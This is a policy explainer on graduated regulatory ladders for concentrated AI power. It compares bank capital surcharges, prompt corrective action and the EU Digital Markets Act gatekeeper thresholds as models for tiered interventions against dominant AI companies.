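# Graduated Responses to the Concentration of AI Power: Matching Tiers of Intervention to Measured Levels

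## What a graduated response ladder is

A graduated response ladder is a regulatory scheme in which public intervention grows stronger in steps as some measured quantity rises. For AI, the proposed quantity is the power a company or other actor holds because of the AI it builds, runs or controls. Near the bottom of the ladder, the actor has to publish information and let auditors in. Further up, a public authority reviews its plans before they take effect or requires it to share infrastructure with rivals. At the top, the authority can force it to sell or split off part of its business. Parts of this idea are already in force in other areas. The largest global banks must hold extra capital that rises with a score of their systemic importance, and the EU Digital Markets Act (DMA) places special duties on very large online platforms. No jurisdiction yet ties a full ladder to AI power.

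### AI power and its forms

AI power concentration means that a few actors hold a growing share of the ability to build, run or direct advanced AI, and of the economic and political influence that this ability gives. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, adapt a definition from the sociologist Max Weber, defining power as the extent to which an actor can get the results it wants, even when others resist. This definition covers both a cloud company and an army, so it helps to distinguish the forms of power that a ladder might have to measure.

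Market power is the ability to set prices or terms because customers and rivals have no better alternative. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) traces market power in AI to control over computing capacity, cloud services, data, software and distribution, and identifies the harm as dependence, because workers, smaller firms and governments find it hard to leave. An anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that polled 272 specialists, described how established firms could use exclusive supply deals, bundling and patent suits to put pressure on new laboratories.

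Control of AI chips and computing capacity is highly concentrated. According to Stead and Hobbs, Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google together control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. These figures measure sales, manufacturing and installed machines, and the leading companies are different in each. A developer that owns the best model but rents all its machines would not appear in any of them.

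Political power is influence over laws, officials, armed force and what people believe. Companies can use market power to gain it. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites the economist Luigi Zingales's argument that a firm which dominates its market has the resources and motive to seek political influence, and that market power and political power then reinforce each other. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that governments can gain political power from AI directly, through surveillance and automated administration. This is a problem for a response ladder, because a government would normally operate it.

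Stead and Hobbs reserve the word "extreme" for a scenario in which AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, they use that power to disempower a majority of people, and the disempowerment becomes entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. In their account, entrenchment is possible because AI could reduce leaders' dependence on other people's cooperation. Heads of state have always needed generals and officials who could refuse, and company leaders have needed boards and senior executives, but loyal AI systems could make those people unnecessary. Automation could also remove the leverage that ordinary people get from their labour.

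Most of what a regulator can measure concerns the acquisition of power. A company's share of the world's chips is evidence of what it could do, but little evidence of what it will do or whether others could stop it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentration alone does not establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts either has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why correction fails. This is a good reason not to break up a company because of one number. It is a weaker reason to do nothing until harm appears, since entrenchment, if it comes, would remove the ability to respond later. A ladder is meant to address both concerns by allowing light measures on weak evidence and reserving burdensome ones for strong evidence.

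### The parts of a ladder

A graduated response ladder relies on indicators, which are measured signs of power such as a share of computing capacity, users or revenue. A score combines several indicators into one number by weighting and adding them. Researchers have begun to propose such indices for AI, including *The AI Power Disparity Index*. A threshold is a level of the score, or of a single indicator, at which the response changes. A tier is one step of the ladder, with its own duties or remedies.

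*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that most risks vary continuously while thresholds set discrete boundaries, so a useful threshold is a compromise between what policymakers care about and what they can measure. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) put 98 statements to 166 experts. The participants generally wanted several types of threshold, each with its own purpose, and wanted outsiders to be able to verify them, but they were unsure how many tiers there should be. The survey covered the risks of AI systems rather than the power of their owners, but there is no obvious reason why the number of tiers should be easier to settle for power.

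A trigger is the event that moves an actor into a tier. With an automatic trigger, the tier takes effect when the score crosses the threshold, without a fresh judgment by an official or court. A trigger can also be an official's decision, such as a designation, which places a company or service in a regulated class. A company designated under the DMA is called a "gatekeeper". A rebuttable presumption falls between the two, because it treats size as proof of power unless the company shows otherwise. The executor is the body that puts the tier into effect, such as an agency, a court or a legislature. The exit rule is the condition under which an actor moves back down. Without one, a company whose power has faded would keep its burdens indefinitely.

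The tiers themselves could take many shapes. Five cover most of what people have proposed.

| Tier | What the company must do | What stays in its own hands |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Disclosure and audit | Report set facts about its size, systems and conduct, and admit outside auditors | All business decisions |
| 2. Mandatory review | Submit certain plans to a public authority before carrying them out | Everything outside the reviewed plans |
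| 3. Access duties | Let rivals or customers use its data, systems or infrastructure on set terms | Ownership, and growth |
| 4. Limits on growth or acquisitions | Stay below a cap, or refrain from buying certain firms | What it already owns |
| 5. Structural remedies | Sell or separate a business | The businesses that remain |

Measures lower in the table are more intrusive, and mistakes in applying them are harder to undo. An agency can cancel a reporting duty with a notice, but it has no easy way to reverse the divestiture of a cloud business. The fifth tier also groups under one name measures that would split the supply chain at different places. AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* gives several examples of structural separation, including keeping cloud companies out of the market for foundation models (the large general models on which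 other products rest), making the big technology firms divest their cloud businesses, and stopping chip designers from investing in AI developers.

### Climbing with power and climbing with misconduct

The best-known ladder in the theory of regulation is the enforcement pyramid of the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite. A company moves up it by breaking rules, regardless of its size. *Consequences of Tit‑for‑Tat Enforcement* describes such pyramids as "sanction ladders" with coercion as the last resort, and calls the model arguably the most influential account of regulatory enforcement in recent years.

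*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) gives the example of an inspector who begins with persuasion. If that fails, the response escalates step by step to a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, temporary suspension of the company's licence to operate, and finally permanent revocation. The steps form a pyramid because most cases should end at the wide base. The underlying strategy is tit-for-tat, from game theory, in which a player cooperates until the other player cheats, retaliates when it does, and forgives as soon as it cooperates again.

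They argue for starting low partly because punishment is expensive. A mining inspectorate that prefers it "will spend more time in court than in mines". Their other reason concerns motives. Braithwaite had interviewed executives and followed inspectors in the pharmaceutical, coal and nursing home industries, and found managers who quite often did costly things to comply with the law when the risk of a penalty was close to zero. Treating such people as crooks insults them and teaches the whole industry to resist. It also leaves inspectors with less information, because staff gave tip-offs to those who arrived as friendly persuaders and told the stern ones little.

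But companies that care only about profit can exploit a regulator that relies on persuasion alone, so the severe sanction has to exist. It also has to be believable. Ayres and Braithwaite's most useful observation for AI is probably that an agency is weak if its only sanction is a drastic one. A broadcasting regulator that can only take a television station off the air can hardly ever do so, politically or morally, and the stations know it. Intermediate sanctions restore the threat, because the regulator can answer each refusal with a step it might really take. They also make stalling unprofitable, when it would otherwise be rational even for a firm that could comply cheaply.

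The argument about credibility applies almost entirely to a ladder of power. A competition authority that can only request information or break a company up is in the same position as the broadcasting regulator, and access duties or limits on acquisitions would give it intermediate options. The argument about motives applies less well. A company moves down the enforcement pyramid by complying, which is within its control. It may move up a ladder of power merely by making a product that people want, and it moves down only if it shrinks, it gives something up, or others catch up. A higher tier is therefore not a punishment and must be justified as prevention. The reasons to start low also change. They are that the measurement is uncertain and the top tiers are hard to reverse, and they have little to do with managers' goodwill. The threat of higher tiers may also deter growth that would have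 benefited everybody, or encourage companies to rearrange their books to stay below the threshold.

Ayres and Braithwaite allow for both sorts of ladder. They wanted regulation to respond to an industry's structure as well as its conduct, and they warned that their example pyramid would not suit banking. A law can also combine the two sorts, setting a company's duties according to its power and the response to any breach according to its conduct.

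### What exists for AI so far

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines the rules of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU but not the United States or China. Only 22 percent of the provisions it covers are in binding law. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Almost every evaluation body in the sample lacks the power to act on what it finds, whereas a graduated response ladder connects findings to consequences.

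The binding thresholds mostly concern training. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) is presumed to pose a systemic risk, and its provider takes on extra duties. California's Senate Bill 53 sets its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares these regimes and finds that none attaches an obligation to inference, the running of a finished model, so a company could run a large part of the world's AI without crossing any threshold by doing so. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* records that some American bills also consider cost or revenue. Revenue describes the company rather than the model, but these bills use it to help determine who the rules cover, and they set no higher tiers that would trigger access duties or separation.

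*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) comes closest to proposing a full ladder. It borrows from bank regulation to create a class of "Systemically Important AI Institutions", laboratories whose failure or compromise would have consequences across the sector. Their safety requirements would scale with their overall footprint and include isolation from networks, caps on the speed of deployment and independent audits. The proposal has indicators, tiers and a form of exit, since some controls relax when progress slows. But it addresses accidents and misuse, so a laboratory could meet every requirement while its market share and influence over government kept growing.

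AI companies have written ladders of a kind. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published policies on severe risks. Nine of the policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. One example is the ability to give a novice real help in making a biological weapon. OpenAI's policy has two main levels. At "High", safeguards must be in place before release, and at "Critical", they must be in place during development. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the EU AI Act and Senate Bill 53 are among the rules that built on these policies.

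However, capability is a property of a model, while power belongs to whoever controls the model. A capability test would give the same result whether the model belonged to a start-up of fifty people or to a firm that also owned data centers, a phone platform and many government contracts. A chip designer can also hold a great deal of power without ever training a dangerous model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) comes closest to connecting the two, because one of its thresholds concerns AI that could speed up research enough to disrupt "the global balance of power". But the tests for that threshold are whether Anthropic's models could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost, or whether AI progress has doubled in pace for reasons that likely include automation. Neither test measures who gains. Anthropic is also responsible for carrying out the policy, and it states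 that it cannot commit alone to the measures it recommends for the whole industry.

### Four views of the trigger

People who agree that concentrated AI power is a problem disagree about what should trigger a response, and some want no ladder at all. One view is that a score should determine the tier automatically, which would leave officials less room to delay and companies less room to lobby them. Even Mehta accepts this only in part. Crossing a pre-declared danger threshold can tighten controls at once, but under the sector-wide index the coordinator only has to give a public, reasoned decision.

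Others would presume power from size and let the company rebut the presumption. Ordinary cases can then be decided as quickly as under a numerical test, and the burden of argument falls on the company, which has the best information. The drawback is litigation over the exceptions.

A more cautious camp would act only after proof of harm or unlawful conduct. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues similarly that enforcement after the fact should remain the main way to police illicit conduct enabled by AI. It addresses misuse rather than market power, but its position reflects the same instinct that large size is not an offence.

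The last group would separate AI companies at once. One example is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in June 2026, as his office announced in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI would have 90 days to cut its ties to every other line of business, including shared directors and joint ventures, and the Federal Trade Commission would enforce the deadline. The bill's separation rule has a single threshold, so its first intervention is also its most severe.

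## The case for automatic tiers: bank scores and surcharges

People who favour automatic tiers don't trust officials to decide case by case whether to restrain a large company. An official who acts faces immediate lawsuits and angry calls from legislators, while the benefit comes years later and may go unnoticed, so waiting is nearly always more comfortable. In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the general problem, which is that a promise to be strict later is hard to believe if the person making it will have good reasons to relent when the time comes. A rule that removes the choice makes the promise believable.

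The standard example is from the 1980s, when US regulators let many insolvent savings banks stay open. In April 1987, five US senators who had received political donations from the businessman Charles Keating met the regulators examining his Lincoln Savings and Loan. Examiners in San Francisco recommended seizing the bank that spring. Their superiors in Washington took over the case, and the government did not seize Lincoln until April 1989, at a cost to the public of more than $3 billion. Supporters of automatic tiers would say that one could have closed Lincoln without relying on any official's courage. The largest AI companies have far more money than Keating had, and governments are among their customers.

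Automatic tiers also help companies and their investors plan, because anyone who knows the schedule can work out whether a company's next step of growth is worth the extra burden. The Federal Register's *Regulatory Capital Rules* (2015) phased in the American surcharge on the largest banks between January 2016 and January 2019, which gave the banks more than three years' notice of the full surcharge. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said that completing the current revision of the rules would give banks more certainty in their planning, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*. A mechanical rule also treats the government's friends and enemies alike, which should appeal to any AI company that fears retaliation for refusing an official's request.

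### How a global bank gets its surcharge

The capital surcharge on global systemically important banks (G-SIBs) is the working model for this view. A bank's capital is the funding that comes from its owners and absorbs losses before depositors or lenders lose anything. Regulators express it as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more.

The scoring method comes from the Basel Committee, a forum of central banks and bank supervisors, and the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* sets it out in full. Each year the Committee takes data from a sample that includes the world's 75 largest banks. Five categories each count for 20% of the score:

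- size, which has a single indicator, the bank's total exposures;
- activity across borders;
- interconnectedness, or how much the bank owes to other financial firms and they to it, along with the securities it has issued;
- substitutability, or how hard customers would find it to get payments, custody of securities or underwriting from somebody else;
- complexity, which covers privately traded derivatives, assets held for trading or sale, and assets that are hard to value.

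The framework began with twelve indicators, and American rules still use twelve. The Basel version in force since 2021 has a thirteenth, trading volume, under substitutability. For every indicator the calculation is the same:

indicator score = 10,000 × (the bank's amount ÷ the total for all banks in the sample)

A bank with 3% of the sample's total exposures scores 300 for size. The Committee averages the indicators within each category, with smaller weights for trading volume and underwriting, and then averages the five categories. A bank that scores 130 or more is a G-SIB. The Committee divides scores from 130 up into bands 100 points wide, which it calls buckets.

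Suppose a bank has category scores of 350, 300, 400, 250 and 200. The average is 300, so the surcharge is 1.5%. If the bank has $1 trillion in risk-weighted assets, it must hold $15 billion in extra capital. It would reach the next band if its average rose by 30 points. A 150-point rise in one category would be enough, for instance if its share of total exposures grew from 3.5% to 5%. The surcharge would then be 2.0%, or $20 billion.

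The newest list came out in November 2026 and has 29 banks, according to Yicai Global's *FSB Keeps China’s Five Large State-Owned Banks in Same Buckets* (2026). Most of them are in the lower buckets.

| Score | Basel surcharge | Banks on the 2026 list | Surcharge under the second US method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130–229 | 1.0% | 16 | 1.0% |
| 230–329 | 1.5% | 7 | 1.5% |
| 330–429 | 2.0% | 5 | 2.0% |
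| 430–529 | 2.5% | 1 (JPMorgan Chase) | 2.5% |
| 530–629 | 3.5% | 0 | 3.0% |

The Committee deliberately left the 3.5% band empty to warn the bank just below it against growing further. If a bank outgrew that band, the Committee would add another above it, so that further growth could always lead to a higher surcharge.

In 2013 the Committee capped the substitutability category at 500 points because it was raising the scores of banks that dominate payments, custody and underwriting more than intended. The cap matters more for AI than for banking, because substitutability is the formula's closest measure of the dependence that worries people about AI companies. Copying the bank score unchanged would therefore limit the category most needed for assessing AI companies.

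### The second American score

American G-SIBs calculate their score twice, first using Method 1, which follows Basel, and then using Method 2. According to the Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), Method 2 replaces substitutability with the bank's reliance on short-term wholesale funding, meaning money from large lenders who can withdraw it quickly. This component equals the bank's weighted short-term funding divided by its risk-weighted assets, times 350. A bank whose weighted short-term funding is a fifth of its risk-weighted assets gets 70 points.

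For the other categories, method 2 multiplies the bank's own amounts by fixed coefficients instead of dividing them by a world total. Migueis and Peirce (2025) list these coefficients in *Effect of the GSIB surcharge on the systemic risk*. A dollar of "Level 3" assets, which trade so rarely that the bank has to estimate their value, adds about 36 times as much to the score as a dollar of total exposures.

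The bank must then meet whichever surcharge is higher. JPMorgan's Basel band implies 2.5%, but the Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) lists its actual surcharge as 4.5%. Citigroup and Goldman Sachs have surcharges of 3.5%, and State Street has the minimum of 1.0%.

A bank's score under method 1 falls when its rivals grow faster than it does, while its score under method 2 rises with its own balance sheet, whatever its rivals do. Regulators designing an AI score would have to choose between these methods or, as the United States does for banks, use both. If four AI laboratories each doubled their computing capacity in a year while nobody else grew much, a score based on shares would capture some of the change. If the whole industry doubled, it would capture none, although every company in the industry would have gained power over the people outside it.

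### What the surcharge does to a bank

The surcharge is a capital buffer the bank holds on top of the minimum, not a fine it pays to anyone. JPMorgan's full requirement of 11.5% consists of a 4.5% minimum and two buffers totaling 7%, the 4.5% surcharge and a 2.5% buffer that depends partly on a yearly stress test.

A bank may use its capital buffer, but the more it uses, the less it can pay out. The US federal regulation *Capital conservation buffer, countercyclical capital buffer amount, and GSIB surcharge*, published online in the eCFR, sets the limits. A bank that has used up to a quarter of its buffer can spend at most 60% of its recent income on dividends, share buybacks and discretionary bonuses. The limit falls to 40% in the second quarter of the buffer, 20% in the third and zero in the last. JPMorgan would therefore have to stop payouts once its capital ratio fell to 6.25%, which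 is still well above the minimum.

The limit on payouts takes effect without an order from any official. The bank calculates its ratio at the end of each quarter, and the limit applies in the next one. The Federal Reserve's board can allow a payout on request if it decides that the payout would not endanger the bank or defeat the rule's purpose. This design is probably the best thing an AI ladder could borrow from banking, because the steps are small and easy to reverse, and the cost falls on the owners and managers, who can fix the problem.

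### Who scores, who publishes and who enforces

Banks send their figures to national supervisors, and the Basel Committee runs the calculation and makes recommendations. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the major economies, settles the outcome with national authorities and publishes the list each November. It cannot compel a bank to do anything. According to the FSB's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025), national authorities impose the requirements (in the United States, the Federal Reserve).

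The model case for automatic tiers leaves some room for judgment. Supervisors can propose overriding the formula's result for a bank, though the Basel Committee expects them to do so only in rare and exceptional cases, with documented evidence. A home supervisor who wants a lower requirement for its own bank needs a stronger justification than one who wants a higher requirement, and the reverse is true for a foreign authority. The Committee presents this as a consequence of setting minimum standards, but it also guards against governments favouring their national champions, which they have in AI too.

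The exit rule also works. *BNP Paribas faces G-Sib capital hike as MUFG wins relief* (Walker, 2026) reported that, under the 2026 assessment, BNP Paribas's surcharge would rise to 2% and MUFG's would fall to 1%. A decrease normally applies at once, while an increase applies from the January fourteen months after the list is published, which for BNP Paribas means January 2028.

Predictability requires that delay, which would be a serious drawback for AI. The 2025 list is based mostly on data from the end of 2024 and takes effect in January 2027, two years later. On the same timetable, a regulator that measured AI companies at the end of 2022, a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT, would have imposed its first duties in January 2025.

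A formula does not end lobbying either. In 2026, the Federal Reserve proposed changes to its surcharge rules, including one that would have stopped dividing short-term funding by risk-weighted assets. *Clash of titans* (Volkova, 2026) reported that JPMorgan and Bank of America raised concerns about this change, while Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley backed it. Supporters of automatic tiers can fairly reply that lobbying over a formula is easier to see and harder for any one company to win. The banks argued in public, on opposite sides, about a rule for all of them, whereas Keating's senators pleaded in private for his bank.

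### Prompt corrective action

A surcharge of a few percentage points of capital is a mild consequence. The best precedent for severe steps triggered by a number is prompt corrective action, which Congress created in 1991 in response to the savings and loan crisis. The agency that supervises a bank places it in one of five categories, ranked by how weak its capital is. The full test uses several ratios, and the worst one determines the category. The table gives common equity as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, except in the last row.

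| Category | Capital | What must follow |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 6.5% or more | Nothing |
| Adequately capitalised | 4.5% to 6.5% | The bank needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 4.5% | The bank files a plan to restore its capital, stops dividends, limits its growth, and needs approval for acquisitions, new branches and new lines of business |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 3% | The agency must also impose at least one stronger measure, such as a forced share sale or merger, or the dismissal of directors; executive bonuses and raises need approval |
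| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | A receiver or conservator takes over within 90 days, unless the agency and the deposit insurer agree that another course would be better |

Bank regulation already sets numerical triggers for many of the measures people propose for AI, including advance review of acquisitions, limits on growth and the forced sale of the company. The courts have long let regulators seize a failing bank first and hear its objections afterwards.

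The results have been disappointing. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the scheme in 2011, after its heavy use in the financial crisis. Every bank that went through prompt corrective action because of falling capital and then failed had caused losses to the deposit insurance fund. As a share of the banks' assets, those losses were about as large as the losses from failed banks that had never entered the scheme. The auditors blamed the trigger, because capital falls only after loans have gone bad and earnings have dropped, when it may be too late to save the bank. Measures of earnings and liquidity gave better warning. Regulators had the discretion to act sooner but did not use it consistently. Most regulators still thought the scheme useful, because it pushed banks to raise capital and made closures more orderly.

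Silicon Valley Bank's failure shows the danger of relying on a single indicator. At the end of 2022 the bank had around $15 billion in unrealised losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity, nearly as much as its equity. Accounting rules let it leave those losses out of its capital, so it counted as well capitalised. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew about $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day. It went from the lowest tier of intervention to the highest without passing through any in between. Two days later the government used an exception in the law to guarantee all of the bank's deposits, including amounts above the insurance limit.

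The Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had seen weaknesses at the bank but had not pushed hard enough to get them fixed. Supporters of automatic tiers would predict this, so the case does not show that judgment beats rules. The better lesson is that a trigger needs an indicator that moves before the harm does. AI revenue and market share may well lag as much as bank capital, since both tend to follow the contracts and data centers that produce them.

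Whatever indicator is chosen, a ladder of interventions for AI power would also have to act against companies when they are strongest, whereas prompt corrective action acts against banks when they are weakest, after they have lost their money and most of their allies. Regulators have found it hard to be firm even with nearly insolvent banks, and would probably find it harder with a powerful AI company.

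### Two bright lines

A single threshold can also work without a series of tiers. Section 622 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform law of 2010, bars a financial company from merging with or taking control of another if the combined company would have more than 10% of the liabilities of all financial companies. The Federal Reserve doesn't have to show that the merger would harm competition or that anyone has done wrong. It can allow exceptions, including for the purchase of a failing bank. This exception tends to matter in a crisis, when only the biggest firms can afford to buy. In May 2023, JPMorgan already held more than 10% of the country's deposits, which put it above a similar cap from 1994, but it could still buy First Republic Bank because that cap also has an exception for failing banks.

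Under the section 622 cap, a company can pass 10% by attracting customers and faces no restriction until it tries to buy another company. That is a defensible compromise for banks, which grow largely by merging, but a similar rule for AI would miss much of how laboratories grow. They build data centers and sign supply deals, and they can sometimes hire another company's staff without buying the company. In 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI start-up Inflection and paid to license its models, while Inflection remained independent.

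The "windfall clause" is a bright line designed for AI. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) proposed that AI companies bind themselves in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. Their illustrative schedule works like income tax brackets and measures profit against gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of gross world product, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that.

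If world product were a round $120 trillion, a company that made a profit of 2% of it, or $2.4 trillion, would owe 1% of the slice between $120 billion and $1.2 trillion, which is $10.8 billion, and 20% of the remaining $1.2 trillion, which is $240 billion. The total, about $251 billion, would be a little over a tenth of its profits.

The clause is well timed because a company can sign it before knowing whether it will be the winner. Signing early costs very little in expectation, since the company will probably never make such profits. This is the clearest argument for a schedule known in advance. But the clause is voluntary, and it transfers money but not control. The company in the example would have given away an enormous sum and still have more than $2 trillion of profit from a single year, along with all of its models and machines.

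### What would an AI surcharge be charged on?

The logic of the bank surcharge is fairly simple. The expected harm from a bank is the probability that it fails multiplied by the damage its failure would do. When the Federal Reserve set its surcharges in 2015, it aimed to bring the expected harm from a G-SIB down to that of an ordinary large bank:

probability<sub>G-SIB</sub> × damage<sub>G-SIB</sub> = probability<sub>ordinary</sub> × damage<sub>ordinary</sub>

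If a G-SIB's failure would do four times the damage of an ordinary bank's, it needs enough extra capital to make it a quarter as likely to fail. The Basel Committee deliberately bases the score only on the estimated damage, and the extra capital then reduces the likelihood of failure.

Half of the reasoning behind bank surcharges applies to AI power. A power score could estimate how much damage an actor could do to others if it chose to, but requiring more capital would not make that damage less likely. A bank fails because it has run out of money, whereas a company that abuses its position usually has plenty. Making a dominant AI company hold more equity would protect it from bankruptcy and, if anything, make it harder to dislodge. Capital surcharges suit only a narrower AI risk, that a company on which hospitals and ministries depend goes bankrupt and their systems stop working. A reserve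 that grew with the number of institutions that depend on the company would make sense for that risk.

The bank scale would not fit AI either. JPMorgan, at the top of the list, scores between 430 and 529, so it accounts for roughly 5% of the activity the formula measures. Stead and Hobbs attribute two-thirds of AI computing capacity to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, an average of about 22% each, or some 2,200 points on that one indicator. The American version of method 1 adds a percentage point for every 100 points beyond the 3.5% band, so a bank with that score would face a surcharge of 19.5%. A real AI score would be lower because it would average in other indicators. Even so, regulators designed the bank scale for an industry whose leader has about 5% of the market, and they would have to calibrate an AI version from scratch.

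A surcharge also needs a base. For banks, it is a percentage of risk-weighted assets, which they already report, but AI has no equivalent. Profit is easy to audit, but it misses companies that gain power while losing money, as OpenAI did when it lost billions of dollars in 2024. AI revenue is hard to separate from other revenue when a company builds AI into its search engine and office software. Computing capacity is physical and countable, and it is a closer measure of power than profit or AI revenue, provided the rule counts rented machines as well as owned ones.

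The right base for the surcharge depends on its purpose. As a levy, it would raise public money and spread some of the gains from AI. It would do little to limit power unless the rate were high, and a company could pass much of the cost on to customers who cannot easily leave.

A surcharge in kind looks more promising. The company would set aside a percentage of its computing capacity for universities, public bodies and small firms, and the percentage would rise with its score. A company with 20% of the world's capacity and a 2% surcharge would give up 0.4% of the world's capacity and keep 19.6%. That small reduction could be a very large addition for a university department or a small public agency. Like a bank's buffer, the reserve could grow or shrink each year without anyone having to sell a business. Its weakness is that somebody has to allocate the capacity, and if the government does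 so, it gains some of the company's power.

The last possible purpose is to deter growth, but the banking precedent for this is weak. Migueis and Peirce found only limited evidence that banks hold back as they approach a threshold. This may be because moving up a band costs them little. The bank with $1 trillion in risk-weighted assets would need $5 billion more in equity, but it keeps that money and earns a return on whatever it funds. If equity costs five percentage points a year more than borrowing, the requirement costs the bank $250 million a year. An AI company that expects to win a market worth trillions would readily pay that. A charge high enough to deter it would in practice cap its growth, so a regulator would need evidence as strong as for an explicit cap.

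## The case for presuming power from size and allowing rebuttal

A bank that thinks its score overstates its importance can do little except shrink. Under a rebuttable presumption, it could argue that the score is misleading in its case. Supporters of this design want the speed of automatic tiers without their main weakness, that a formula applies even where its result makes no sense. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) is the main working example.

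Defenders of this presumption usually start by pointing out that ordinary competition law is slow. The European Commission can punish a company for abusing a dominant position under Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union only after it defines a market, proves that the company dominates it and shows that the company's conduct could harm competition. In November 2010 the Commission opened an investigation into whether Google ranked its own price-comparison service above rival ones. It fined Google €2.42 billion in June 2017, and the last appeal ended in September 2024. A small rival can easily go out of business in that time, and almost none of today's AI industry existed when the case began.

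The DMA replaces most of this work with numerical thresholds. The Commission looks at a company's size and number of users, and a company above the thresholds takes on duties that lawmakers wrote in advance. Defenders accept that the thresholds will sometimes produce the wrong result and rely on the company to point out the mistake.

### The thresholds and the timetable

Article 3 of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) sets three requirements for a gatekeeper. Lawyers could argue for years about whether a company meets each one, so the article gives each a numerical threshold.

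| Requirement | When the Commission may presume it |
|---|---|
| The company has a significant impact on the EU market | Its EU turnover was at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or its average market value was at least €75 billion in the last one, and it offers the same core platform service in at least three member states |
| The service is an important gateway for businesses to reach end users | It had at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last financial year |
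| The company's position is entrenched and durable, or soon will be | The service met both user thresholds in each of the last three financial years |

The presumption applies only if a company meets all of these conditions. In the bank score, by contrast, a high figure in one category makes up for a low figure in another. Nvidia's market value is many times €75 billion, but chips are not a core platform service, so the presumption cannot apply to it.

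After meeting the thresholds, the company has two months to notify the Commission. The Commission then has 45 working days from receiving complete information to designate it, and the company has six months to comply. A company could therefore be subject to the full set of duties a little over ten months after crossing the last threshold. If the company stays silent, the Commission can designate it using whatever information is available. The Commission must review at least every three years whether each gatekeeper still meets the requirements, and a gatekeeper can ask for a review whenever the facts change substantially.

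The European Commission designated the first six gatekeepers on 5 September 2023, four months after the law began to apply. By the end of 2025 there were seven gatekeepers (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft), with 23 services between them, according to the Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026).

### ByteDance and the standard for rebuttal

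A company that meets the thresholds can argue in its notification that it "exceptionally" does not meet the requirements behind them. Its arguments must be well substantiated and "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Within the 45 working days, the Commission can reject arguments that do not meet this standard. If they do meet it, the Commission can open a market investigation, which it aims to finish within five months.

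ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was the first company to test these words in court, and it lost. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2024) summarises the judgment, which the General Court (the lower of the EU's two courts) gave in July 2024, eight months after ByteDance sued. ByteDance argued that its market value came mostly from China and that its EU turnover was low. The judges replied that its high value and many European users together showed its financial resources and earning potential. ByteDance also argued that TikTok's users had accounts on other networks and that TikTok was smaller than Facebook or Instagram. The judges noted that TikTok had reached half their size within a few years and that young users spent more time on it than on any rival.

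ByteDance's last argument is the most relevant to AI. The company described itself as a challenger and pointed out that Meta and Google had copied TikTok's main features and grown fast by doing so. The court agreed that TikTok had been a challenger in 2018, but found that it had since consolidated its position despite the copies.

ByteDance appealed, and the Court of Justice, the EU's top court, heard the case on 12 May 2026. Reuters' *TikTok challenges EU 'gatekeeper' status at Europe's top court* (2026) described it as the first gatekeeper challenge to reach that court. Courthouse News reported that ByteDance's lawyers argued at the hearing that a law meant for entrenched companies was also catching fast-growing firms still fighting for market share. The Commission answered that TikTok's rapid growth was a reason to apply the law, which exists to stop platforms from becoming untouchable.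 An AI laboratory that took a large share of users from Google in three years would face the same dispute. The Commission's answer is persuasive if early positions in a market tend to last. In AI the evidence for that is still thin, since the leading model has changed often, though control of computing capacity has changed much less.

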